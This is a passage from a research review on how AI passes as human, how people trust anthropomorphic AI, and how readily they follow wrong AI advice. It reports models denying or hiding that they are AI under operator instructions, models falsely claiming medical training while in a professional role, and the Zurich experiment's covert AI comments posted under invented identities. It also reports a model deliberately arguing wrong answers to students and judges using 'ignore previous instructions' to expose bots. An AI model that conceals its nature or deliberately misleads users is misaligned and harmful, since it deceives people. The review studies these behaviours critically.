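People can't use this protection if they don't realise they are talking to an AI. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a human and a machine and tries to pick out the human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 such games of up to five minutes with 126 students and 158 online volunteers. They later ran 396 games of 15 minutes with new volunteers, as reported in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026). The table shows the percentage of games in which the judge mistook the machine for the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

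| System | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with a persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without a persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, the 1960s program | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% | not tested |

When GPT-4.5 had a persona, judges picked it as the human over the real person nearly three times out of four. Jones and Bergen had told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without the persona, judges picked it half as often, even though the researchers still told it to convince them that it was human and gave it recent news to talk about. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can appear human but are worse at working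 out how to do so. However, anyone who wants to use a model to deceive people can write the persona for it.

The judges mostly used ineffective strategies to tell humans from AI. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about things like opinions and emotions in half. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because models have read so much about such experiences. Judges did better when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, although the judges who did this may just have been more skilful. Judges who knew more about language models or often used chatbots had no consistent advantage.

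The judges also knew that one of their two partners was a machine. People chatting with a stranger online have no such warning, so they may do worse. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier and much larger game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot and then guessed which it was. They were right in only 60% of the games against a bot. Machines may still be easier to detect in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time, compared with 63% for the best of nine AI judges.

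Making an AI seem human can make it less persuasive if it persuades by giving information. GPT-4.5 passed as human by using slang and a casual manner. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study was more persuasive than the debaters because it sent long, instant replies, and it lost this advantage when it had to write at a human pace. A campaign that wanted to pass off its chatbot as human in live chat might therefore have to make it less persuasive. The loss would be smaller on a forum or by email, where people expect long messages and slow replies.

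Passing as human could be more useful for getting things like jobs or information than for winning agreement. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. The institute has also run games in which 16,000 people had a reason to keep information from their partner if the partner was an AI. Gausen calls the AI systems superhuman at extracting that information.

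### Whether models admit to being AI

People who suspect they are talking to an AI can ask, but surprisingly few do. For *RealityTest* (2026), a set of tests from the AI Security Institute, researchers surveyed 503 British adults. About 63% recalled being unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. The researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries descriptions of conversations where this was unclear and asked what they would say next to find out.

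Only 31% of the answers were direct questions such as "Are you a bot?" Another 18% asked about the partner's life, for example whether they were married, and 11% asked for a demonstration such as a video call. In 37% of cases, people didn't openly probe, though some had misunderstood the task. Direct questions were least common in scenarios involving deception, such as scams and dating. On a dating app, asking might offend a real match.

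The researchers asked the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion. The role instructions didn't mention disclosure. Text models said they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model, and speech models between 10% and 57%. Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed most often, while GPT-5.1 disclosed 86% of the time and GPT-4o 13%. The remaining answers include evasions as well as claims to be human, so a model with a low disclosure rate didn't necessarily lie in all its other answers.

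How often models disclosed that they were AI varied more with the wording of the question than with the choice of model. Disclosure was also less common in scenarios built around deception, where people were least likely to ask.

The company or person running a chatbot, known as its operator, can also suppress disclosure easily. The researchers tested the three best text models and the three best speech models under different instructions. With no role to play, the models disclosed that they were AI in 75% to 91% of conversations. With a role, this fell to between 52% and 78%. Adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" reduced it to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from almost 90% with no role to less than 5% with that sentence added. A model's honesty under ordinary instructions therefore does little to protect people from a scammer who writes the instructions, and laws that require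 disclosure have to bind operators as well as developers.

An operator can also cause a model to hide that it is an AI without asking it to. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, gave sixteen models with downloadable weights the role of a human professional, then asked how they had acquired their knowledge and what its limits were. The models acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of their answers when they had no professional role, but in 36% when they had one. The rate was lowest for the role of a neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience, and some models falsely claimed to have attended medical school and trained as surgical residents.

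These questions are less direct than asking "Are you an AI?", and the assigned role described the model as a human expert. Diep also tested instructions meant to increase disclosure. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised the neurosurgeon's disclosure rate only from 23% to 26%, but "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 67%. The models could evidently tell the truth while staying in the role, but many did so only when explicitly instructed to.

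It is less obvious what a model should do when the user has chosen to role-play. Someone who asks a wizard in a game about his childhood probably doesn't want to be told that the character is an AI. Under the rules proposed in *Disclosure By Design* (2026), a model could answer that question in character but would have to drop the role if the user sincerely asked whether it was an AI. This protects role-play, but it would also let a chatbot on a dating site answer "How many cats do you have?" without revealing that it is an AI. Questions of that kind were the second most common form of probing in the AI Security Institute's study.

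### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. They posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary members. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its users had not agreed to take part.

The AI wrote some comments under invented identities, such as a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, a second model inferred each user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts so that the AI could tailor its reply. The researchers falsely told the model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

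Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. According to the researchers' draft paper, tailored AI comments earned a delta 18% of the time, untailored ones 17%, and those from a version trained to imitate the forum's successful comments 9%. The draft gave a rate of about 3% for human comments and reported that users never raised the suspicion that AI had written the other comments.

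The draft therefore described AI as three to six times as persuasive as people, but the comparison wasn't controlled. The human figure included anything members chose to post, even hasty replies, and members award deltas out of courtesy as well as to report a changed mind. The tiny gain from tailoring is consistent with Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' finding that personal data adds little. The experiment also had no version in which the AI was disclosed, so it can't show how much concealment helped.

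Hiding the AI's authorship probably helped some comments persuade readers. A reader can assess an argument about policing without knowing who wrote it, but "I was abused and I see it differently" is evidence only if it happened to someone. With an AI label, readers would have known that nobody had lived through the experience. Gallegos and colleagues and Boissin and colleagues tested AI that argued from facts, so their experiments provide little evidence about this kind of persuasion.

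The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. They objected that the researchers had manipulated people without consent, including people discussing painful subjects, and had impersonated victims of abuse. They also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the university's ethics commission again. The commission had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The researchers replied that they had reviewed each comment for harm before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They argued that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic.

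The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter ethical review.

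## Do names, faces, voices and bodies make AI more trusted and more persuasive?

Giving a chatbot a human name changes very little. A friendly conversational style makes it seem slightly more human and, in some experiments, more trustworthy. The clearest effects on behaviour come from talking avatars and robots in the same room, though it is unclear from most of these experiments which feature was responsible. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether giving AI human traits leads people to follow bad advice.

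Most participants in these experiments knew they were dealing with a machine, so if a name or a face influenced them, it wasn't because they thought they were talking to a person.

### Names and life stories

*Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a name and a life story help a chatbot raise money. Students visited a mock website for an animal rescue charity and chatted with its bot. A researcher in another room typed all the bot's replies from a script. In one version, the bot had a robot avatar, called itself Benji and said that it loved animals and had worked for the charity for two years. In the other, it had no avatar and simply said hello. The bot then made its case with either statistics about animal shelters or a story about a rescued cat that lost a leg. It also asked how much of a possible $10 raffle prize the student would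 donate.

Benji didn't raise significantly more than the nameless bot. But 82% of the students pledged the full $10, so no design could have increased the average pledge much. The final sample was also only 76 students, after the researchers dropped ten who failed a check on whether they had noticed the bot's features.

Benji may not even have seemed more human. Students' ratings of the two versions didn't differ significantly on scales such as humanlike against machinelike. The researchers report an effect on another scale, which asked how likeable, friendly and interesting the bot was, but it wasn't significant among the students who heard the statistics or among those who heard the story. The clearest result was that students who heard the statistics rated Benji less favourably than the nameless bot. The researchers think a plain machine may suit factual arguments better. In one earlier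 donation study they cite, a human name made people more likely to donate, but in another, humanlike language made them less willing to.

A much larger experiment separated the effect of a name from that of other features. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people, mostly Americans, asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser was called either "David" or a code such as "bot#156", had a picture of either a person or a computer, and wrote either in a friendly style with small talk or in a distant, procedural one. Each participant used one of the eight resulting versions. The table shows how much each feature raised ratings of how human the adviser seemed, averaged over the other two features.

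| Feature | Increase on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|
| Human name | 0.01 |
| Human photo | 0.20 |
| Human conversational style | 0.29 |

The name had no effect, and the photo's effect was borderline statistically significant. No feature or combination of features significantly changed people's cognitive trust (confidence in the adviser's competence) or affective trust (a feeling that it is warm and means well).

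How a company describes its product may matter a little more than the product's name. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) compared humanlike descriptions of technical systems with plainer ones. In its first study, when people chose which system they would personally trust, they picked the one described as thinking or knowing 57% of the time. Descriptions that used biological metaphors or presented the system as acting for itself did no better than the plain versions. People may have taken "thinking" as a sign that the system was more capable rather than more human.

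### Conversational style

A chatbot's manner affects people more than its name does. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people take part in more than 2,000 exchanges with chatbots that differed in warmth, competence and empathy. People trusted chatbots more and saw them as more human when they were warmer or showed an understanding of what the user was thinking or feeling. These effects were stronger when the subject was personal, such as relationship advice. Competence also increased trust, but it didn't make the chatbots seem more human.

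*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the question, found that a system can seem more human without gaining trust. The researchers first asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Participants knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim human characteristics. Even so, 68% rated it as humanlike, and 75% rated it as at least somewhat conscious.

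The second figure may reflect the questionnaire more than the chatbot, because a question about consciousness may lead people to consider an idea they wouldn't have had on their own. When the researchers asked people to say in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People more often mentioned how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how quickly it replied (23%).

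The researchers used these answers to design four versions of the chatbot, which they tested on 2,400 people in six countries. One set of changes gave it a human emoji, a local first name ("Alex" in English), informal language and a varying reply speed. The other made it warm, empathetic and eager to build a relationship. The version with both sets scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither.

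Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust through behaviour, using a trust game. In the standard version, a player decides how much to give a partner, the amount grows, and the partner decides how much to give back. Participants could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, and they entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation.

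This is fairly strong evidence that humanlike design doesn't increase trust in a short, harmless chat. One possible reason is that the changes didn't make the chatbot seem more intelligent or competent. But the game measures how generous people expect a chatbot to be, and someone could give it all 100 points without believing what it says about mortgages. The researchers warn that the result may not hold for medical or financial advice, or for emotional support in a crisis.

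The humanlike versions got people to write more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That could help a persuader even if trust stays the same, because attention is hard to get. In the first study, 76% of participants said they would prefer an even more humanlike chatbot, so companies have a commercial reason to build one.

### Differences between countries

How human chatbots seem to people varies by country. Participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave an average rating of 3.98 on the five-point scale, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Ratings didn't differ significantly between men and women, or between heavy and light users of AI.

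Schimmelpfennig and colleagues state in their summary that humanlike design made the chatbot seem more human in every country they sampled. In their detailed results, however, the most humanlike version had a significant effect in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. About 100 people used each version in each country, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect in the last three countries.

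The effects on trust also seemed to vary between countries. In Brazil, people who used the more humanlike chatbot reported more trust in AI and were more likely to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with a name and informal language but no added warmth reduced reported trust. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may be more familiar with humanlike machines and so quicker to notice inauthentic ones.

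That explanation is speculative, and the country results need further testing before they can be treated as findings. The researchers made 108 comparisons, testing three humanlike versions against the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of these would look significant by chance even if humanlike design had no effect anywhere. Still, the study gives good reason not to assume that results from American volunteers apply to everyone.

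### Voices

The best-known evidence that human traits increase trust comes from a driving simulator. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) randomly assigned 100 people to an ordinary car, a self-driving car, or the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. On the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers combined the drivers' answers to questions about trust with how much their heart rates rose after the crash and how startled they looked on video.

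On this combined measure, trust was about half a standard deviation higher for Iris than for the plain self-driving car. Drivers also blamed Iris less for the crash. But the difference in trust came mainly from calmer reactions. Drivers' own ratings of how much they trusted the car didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

The calmer reactions may have had other causes. In the plain self-driving car, the experimenter explained the features and said what was about to happen, while in the other car Iris's recorded voice did this, so the cars also differed in whether people heard a live person or a recording. Heart rate and startle were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.28), so it is doubtful that both measured trust.

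Waytz and colleagues' measure of human-likeness also has a problem. They asked drivers how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. A driver could rate the car highly on all four just because it seemed to be a good self-driving car. And because nobody could have prevented the crash, staying calm wasn't a mistake. The experiment suggests that a voice can reassure people, but it doesn't show that a voice makes them overlook a machine's errors.

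Few studies so far have tested how persuasive language models are when they speak. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that AI persuaders changed people's minds more than control conversations did, in both text and speech. The speech group had only 24 people, who could read a transcript as they listened. In OpenAI's older tests, human speakers were more persuasive than GPT-4o's voice, so a realistic voice is not enough to give AI an advantage.

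An AI's pleasant manner may affect how people experience a conversation more than it changes their opinions. In Frantzi and colleagues' study of spoken conversations about feminism, the AI flattered or accommodated nearly everyone. This affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved. The comparison is limited because few conversations lacked this behavior.

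A cleaner way to test voices is to keep the content the same and change only the delivery. *Future You* (2025) did this with a chatbot that played the participant's older self, using invented memories of the years in between. Some people typed to it, some heard a synthetic version of their own voice, and some also saw an animated portrait made from their photo and aged by software. Later research describes the main effects as similar for all three. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) also cites a four-week trial in which replacing text with either of two voice modes made no significant difference to loneliness or to how much people socialised.

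### Faces and avatars

In 2006, Catherine Zanbaka, Paula Goolkasian and Larry Hodges tested whether a speaker has to be human to persuade people. Participants heard the same persuasive passage from a real person, a virtual human or a virtual cat. The virtual speakers changed attitudes as much as the real people did, and participants rated them more favourably. Men were more persuaded by female speakers and women by male ones, even when the speaker was virtual. The experiment suggests that people respond to animated characters in some of the ways they respond to other people. But every version had a speaker, so it doesn't show whether a face is more persuasive than text.

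Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, did include a text chatbot. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups spoke aloud with an animated avatar: a beluga whale, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. Another group typed to a chatbot, and the last had no conversation. Before and after, participants chose one product from each of four pairs. The products in a pair were similar and had the same price, but one was more sustainable, such as a shampoo with less packaging.

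| Group | Change in sustainable choices | Adjusted difference from no conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Greta Thunberg avatar | +1.07 | 0.61 |
| Beluga whale avatar | +1.00 | 0.49 |
| Emma Watson avatar | +0.89 | 0.48 |
| Unnamed woman avatar | +0.94 | 0.40 |
| Text chatbot | +0.62 | 0.00 |
| No conversation | +0.57 | n/a |

People made more sustainable choices the second time even if they hadn't talked to a chatbot or avatar, probably because repeating the task made its purpose obvious. The text chatbot didn't add to this increase, but all four avatars did, with no significant differences between them. The fairest comparison is between the text chatbot and the avatar of an unnamed woman, since both had an ordinary, neutral persona, and the avatar's effect was larger by 0.40 choices.

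That is good evidence that a talking avatar can influence a simple choice more than a text chatbot. It doesn't show that the face was responsible, because the avatar groups also heard a voice and spoke instead of typing. Looking human doesn't seem to have been essential, since a whale avatar did about as well as three avatars of women. But the whale spoke in the first person about its home and family, so it still had many human traits.

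The text chatbot was also much weaker than the ones in the large persuasion experiments. Its instructions let it bring up one comparison about refill packaging and otherwise give figures only when asked. Chatbots persuade best when they supply a lot of information, so this experiment mostly shows what an avatar adds when the chatbot offers little evidence unprompted. An avatar might add less to a chatbot that can present evidence freely, and could even make it less persuasive, because speech delivers facts more slowly than text.

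The effect was also narrow. Participants didn't actually buy anything, and none of the avatars made them significantly more willing to donate to a climate cause, share climate information or support climate policies. Only the whale significantly improved general environmental attitudes compared with no conversation. Half of the participants returned about two months later, and those in the whale group still made more sustainable choices than the control group. However, some had repeated the conversation in between, and the whale group's choices weren't reliably more sustainable than those of the other avatar groups.

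Trust explains these results poorly. Participants rated how attractive, trustworthy and expert their partner seemed, and these ratings could account statistically for about a quarter of the whale avatar's lead over the text chatbot on product choices. The ratings explained no significant part of the other three avatars' effects, and almost none of the effect of the Greta Thunberg avatar, which influenced choices the most. An avatar may get people to pay attention or make a message easier to remember without making them trust it more.

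Other studies of avatars have had mixed results. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite several reviews that found no consistent advantage to giving an agent a visible form, and an experiment in which an avatar created a stronger sense of company but didn't reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks. A more human face can also make people warier. Reani and colleagues describe a study of a banking assistant in which perceived risk followed the "uncanny valley" pattern, where an almost human appearance unsettles people.

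### Physical bodies

A robot in the room seems to influence people more than the same robot on a screen. In an experiment by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues (2011), a humanoid robot asked people to move books around an office. Some people were in the room with it, while others saw it over live video. Both groups greeted it and cooperated with its ordinary requests. But when it gestured for them to throw a stack of books into the rubbish, those in the room were more likely to comply. They also gave it more personal space.

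Jamy Li (2015) reviewed 33 experiments that compared robots with characters on screens. Robots were generally more persuasive, and people viewed them more positively, when they were physically present. But people responded in much the same way to a real robot shown on a screen and a virtual character. Li concluded that physical presence matters more than having a body. The review counted the results in each direction instead of estimating an average effect, so it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

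In a 2016 study by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a robot guided 26 volunteers, one at a time, to a conference room. For half of them, it performed badly on the way. It might enter the wrong room and drive in circles, or stop moving while a researcher said it had broken down (Computerworld, *People trusted robot an emergency even when it led them astray*). The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 volunteers followed the robot's directions, although they could have left the way they had come in.

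The researchers ran further tests, with 42 volunteers in all. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the only way they found to stop people following the robot was to have it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some people went where it pointed, sometimes towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The volunteers' behavior looks very much like blind trust, but they may have had other reasons to follow the robot. They may have guessed the fire wasn't real, wanted to be polite or assumed following the robot was part of the experiment. The researchers think people saw the robot as an authority figure. CBS News reports that in simulations without an emergency, people were less likely to trust a robot that had made mistakes. Fear and time pressure may therefore have mattered more than anything about the robot.

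The study also didn't test whether human traits increase blind trust, because it didn't compare the robot with a more humanlike one or with a machine that had even fewer human features, such as a moving sign. The robot was a wheeled machine with illuminated pointers for arms and no face or personality. If anything, the experiment suggests that people can follow a machine into danger without finding it very human.

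It is unclear how well these results apply to robots that run on language models. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (Vonschallen et al., 2025) reports that nobody had yet measured how well such robots persuade, for example by recording whether a robot's suggestion leads people to change a decision. In many earlier experiments, a hidden person controlled the robot. The paper points out that this method can't show how a robot would behave when it generates its own replies.

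Familiarity may also weaken people's responses. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent attempt to repeat the classic findings that people treat computers socially. The attempt found narrower evidence of this on ordinary desktop computers, and the researchers who ran it suggested that novelty might explain the difference. Few of the people who met a robot in 2011 or 2016 would have been used to one. Someone who sees a delivery robot every day may be much less inclined to do as it says.

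### Why people who see an AI as human also trust it

In a study by Reani and colleagues, giving an AI adviser a human name, photo and style didn't significantly change trust, but people who saw the adviser as more human trusted it more. The correlation was 0.39 with cognitive trust and 0.59 with affective trust, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers conclude that human features affect trust indirectly, by changing how human the adviser seems.

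That conclusion holds only if seeing an adviser as humanlike makes people trust it, which their experiment can't establish. They randomly assigned the adviser's features, but couldn't assign how human it seemed to each participant. The eight designs explained only 1.6% of the variation in those impressions. Almost all of the variation came from other things, such as differences between participants, which could also affect trust. Someone who is enthusiastic about AI may find an adviser both humanlike and trustworthy.

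Trust could also make an AI adviser seem more human, because people expect sensible advice from a thoughtful person. If that explains the link between the two, giving the adviser more human features wouldn't necessarily make people trust it more.

Some people give high ratings whatever the question, which could also contribute. People who said they knew more about finance also saw the adviser as more human (a correlation of 0.26) and reported more affective trust (0.33). Knowing more about finance seems unlikely to make people trust a friendly chatbot more, so a general tendency to give high ratings is a plausible explanation.

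However, finding no effect of the features on trust is also weak evidence that they have none. If the whole correlation with affective trust were causal, each extra point of perceived anthropomorphism would add about 0.4 points of trust. The friendly style raised perceived anthropomorphism by 0.29 points, so it should have raised trust by about 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Even with 1,256 people, an experiment would miss an effect that small about half the time.

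Trust also depends on which human quality people see in a machine. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. Participants then saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer and could change their own. The answers actually came from earlier participants and were right 62% of the time. People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but if anything they took its advice slightly less often (−0.10). People who considered it intelligent took its advice more often.

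These findings are also correlations, so they don't prove that perceived intelligence causes people to follow advice. Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern in ratings of an AI assistant on a Reddit page. After the researchers accounted for how intelligent the assistant seemed, people who saw it as more human were more likely to think it had their interests at heart, but not reliably more likely to think it was competent or principled.

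### Whether personification breeds blind trust

A direct test of this claim would randomly assign people to a humanlike adviser or a plain one. Both advisers would give the same mixture of right and wrong advice, and researchers would count how often people followed the right advice and the wrong advice. None of the experiments described above did all of this. Robinette's robot gave bad directions, but the experiment didn't include a more or less humanlike robot for comparison. Colombatto and colleagues gave people plenty of wrong advice, but they only measured how human ChatGPT seemed and didn't try to make it seem more or less human. The experiments that varied names, styles and avatars didn't record whether people followed wrong advice.

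The claim that human-like features make AI more trusted and more persuasive is still largely an assumption, although parts of it have some support. Reani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research on robots, which found that anthropomorphism consistently increased trust. Extra trust is a problem only if people trust the system more than it deserves, and an average effect on trust can't show whether they do. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, calls the direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people more susceptible to a chatbot's influence "limited".

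Official bodies give more confident warnings. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) quotes the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, on the risk of "mass persuasion and manipulation" from anthropomorphism. Díaz and colleagues add that researchers still don't fully understand how humanlike features, anthropomorphism and harm are related. The 30 technology workers they interviewed had little guidance on the subject and relied largely on their own partial knowledge.

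These experiments don't rule out the danger. In the two largest text experiments, after a single conversation, people rated the most humanlike version only about 0.4 to 0.6 points higher for human-likeness than the plainest one. A companion with a face, a voice and a memory could seem far more human after months of daily use. The experiments also started with chatbots that most people already found humanlike, so they tested the effect of adding a little more. They didn't include the comparison Shneiderman cared about, which is with a system that doesn't converse at all.

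Researchers also disagree about what happens when a humanlike system makes a mistake. Colombatto and colleagues cite work in which people were slower to lose trust in humanlike agents after seeing them make mistakes. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of humanlike design, warns that people punish errors severely when a system seems more intelligent than it is. Both could be right if people forgive occasional errors but lose trust in a system that keeps making them. In that case, a humanlike manner would be most dangerous in an AI that is nearly always right, because people would have little reason to check it and would readily excuse the few errors they noticed.

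## When do people follow an AI that is wrong or working against them?

People follow wrong AI advice most readily when they are unsure of the answer and never find out whether the AI was right. Many also follow a chatbot that is secretly working for someone else. But people also reject a lot of good advice, because they often can't tell when an AI is right.

### Following too much and too little

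Early research on machine advice found that people relied on it too little. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some bad ones, often preferred a human forecaster even when the algorithm had done better. They called this "algorithm aversion". But in 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The two results are consistent if people start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust when they see mistakes.

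Artur Klingbeil, Cassandra Grützner and Philipp Schreck ran a 2024 experiment with real payments in which people followed advice they believed came from an AI, even when it contradicted their own assessment and other information they had. This over-reliance often left them worse off, and it harmed third parties too.

Expertise only partly protects people from following an AI that is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

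The same people can follow an AI's wrong advice and reject its correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants followed 61% of the wrong advice and rejected 28% of the correct advice. Since most of the advice was correct, about two-thirds of their rejections were mistakes. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted everything, but by using their own judgement they were right at most 64% of the time. Presenting the advice in richer ways made people follow it more often but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

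### A chatbot that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. The questions were so hard that students did no better than guessing. After a warning that the adviser might not always be correct, the students discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which could lie.

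With some students, the AI argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions, and with others it argued for the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The table shows how often students switched to the AI's answer on the fifth question.

| Student's view of the fifth question | Told the correct answers? | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
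|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who got no feedback followed the AI about as often after four wrong answers as after four right ones. The difference between 38% and 48% isn't statistically significant. The bottom two rows are the clearest measure of blind trust, because these students had already answered correctly and the AI was always wrong. Almost half of those who had heard only wrong answers and got no feedback still gave up their correct answer.

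The students caught some of the AI's errors. In the experiment with confident students, when the AI disagreed with them on the first four questions, those without feedback accepted 81% of its correct answers and 48% of its wrong ones. But they didn't conclude that the AI was unreliable. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the bad adviser as wrong more often than the good one, yet they followed both equally.

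Feedback protected people from a consistently bad adviser, but it made them more likely to follow a mistake by one with a good record. Confident students who had seen the AI proved right four times followed its wrong fifth answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who received no feedback. Someone who checks a chatbot a few times and finds it correct may therefore be easier to mislead the next time.

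In a further experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using volunteers recruited online, who all received feedback. When the adviser was wrong on the last question, people followed the AI 63% of the time and the human 33% of the time. They weren't told whether their adviser was an AI or a human, but 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly. A good record also helped the AI much more than the humans. Trust in the AI was high from the first conversation, so its record mostly gave people reasons to keep or lose that trust.

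People were also bad at judging why an adviser was wrong. Students who had learned that the AI misled them every time thought two explanations almost equally likely: that it had made honest mistakes, and that someone had told it to mislead them. The difference matters because an adviser that makes random errors is still worth consulting on other questions, but one with a hostile aim may be most misleading when the stakes are highest.

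These rates are probably higher than in most everyday use, because the questions were designed to be confusing and wrong answers had no consequences for the students. However, prompt feedback protected the students, and people rarely get it in everyday life. Someone who follows a chatbot's career advice may wait years for the result and still not know whether the advice caused it.

### Explanations, confidence and length

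A wrong answer becomes much more convincing when an AI argues for it. Jones and colleagues had some students talk with an AI and gave others only a one-line message stating the supposed answer. On the final question, where the AI was always wrong, 42% switched answers after a conversation and 17% after reading the message. However, conversation also made people more likely to accept true answers than false ones, while the one-line messages did not.

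Written explanations can increase reliance without improving decisions. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, people followed the AI's predictions more often when these came with a neutral explanation than when they came with none. More persuasive wording didn't increase this further, and people given the most extreme wording followed the AI somewhat less than those given the neutral explanation. Reliance on wrong predictions seemed to rise at least as much as reliance on right ones, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve. This happened even though participants learned after every choice whether they had been right.

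The length of an AI's explanation and the confidence it expresses also affect whether people trust its answer. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. In a 2024 experiment on medical questions, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI less often, and answered more accurately, when its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Such phrases give people a reason to check an answer, but they are missing when a model is confidently wrong.

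Fluent advice can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people could consult an AI while answering reasoning questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Faulty advice made them less accurate than people with no AI, yet consulting the AI increased their confidence. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny and letting it override one's own judgement.

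AI advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people were paid for accuracy. The study used questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so it couldn't test whether more reliable advice has the same effect. It would often be sensible to answer instead of saying "I don't know" when the adviser is reliable.

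### Advisers with a financial interest

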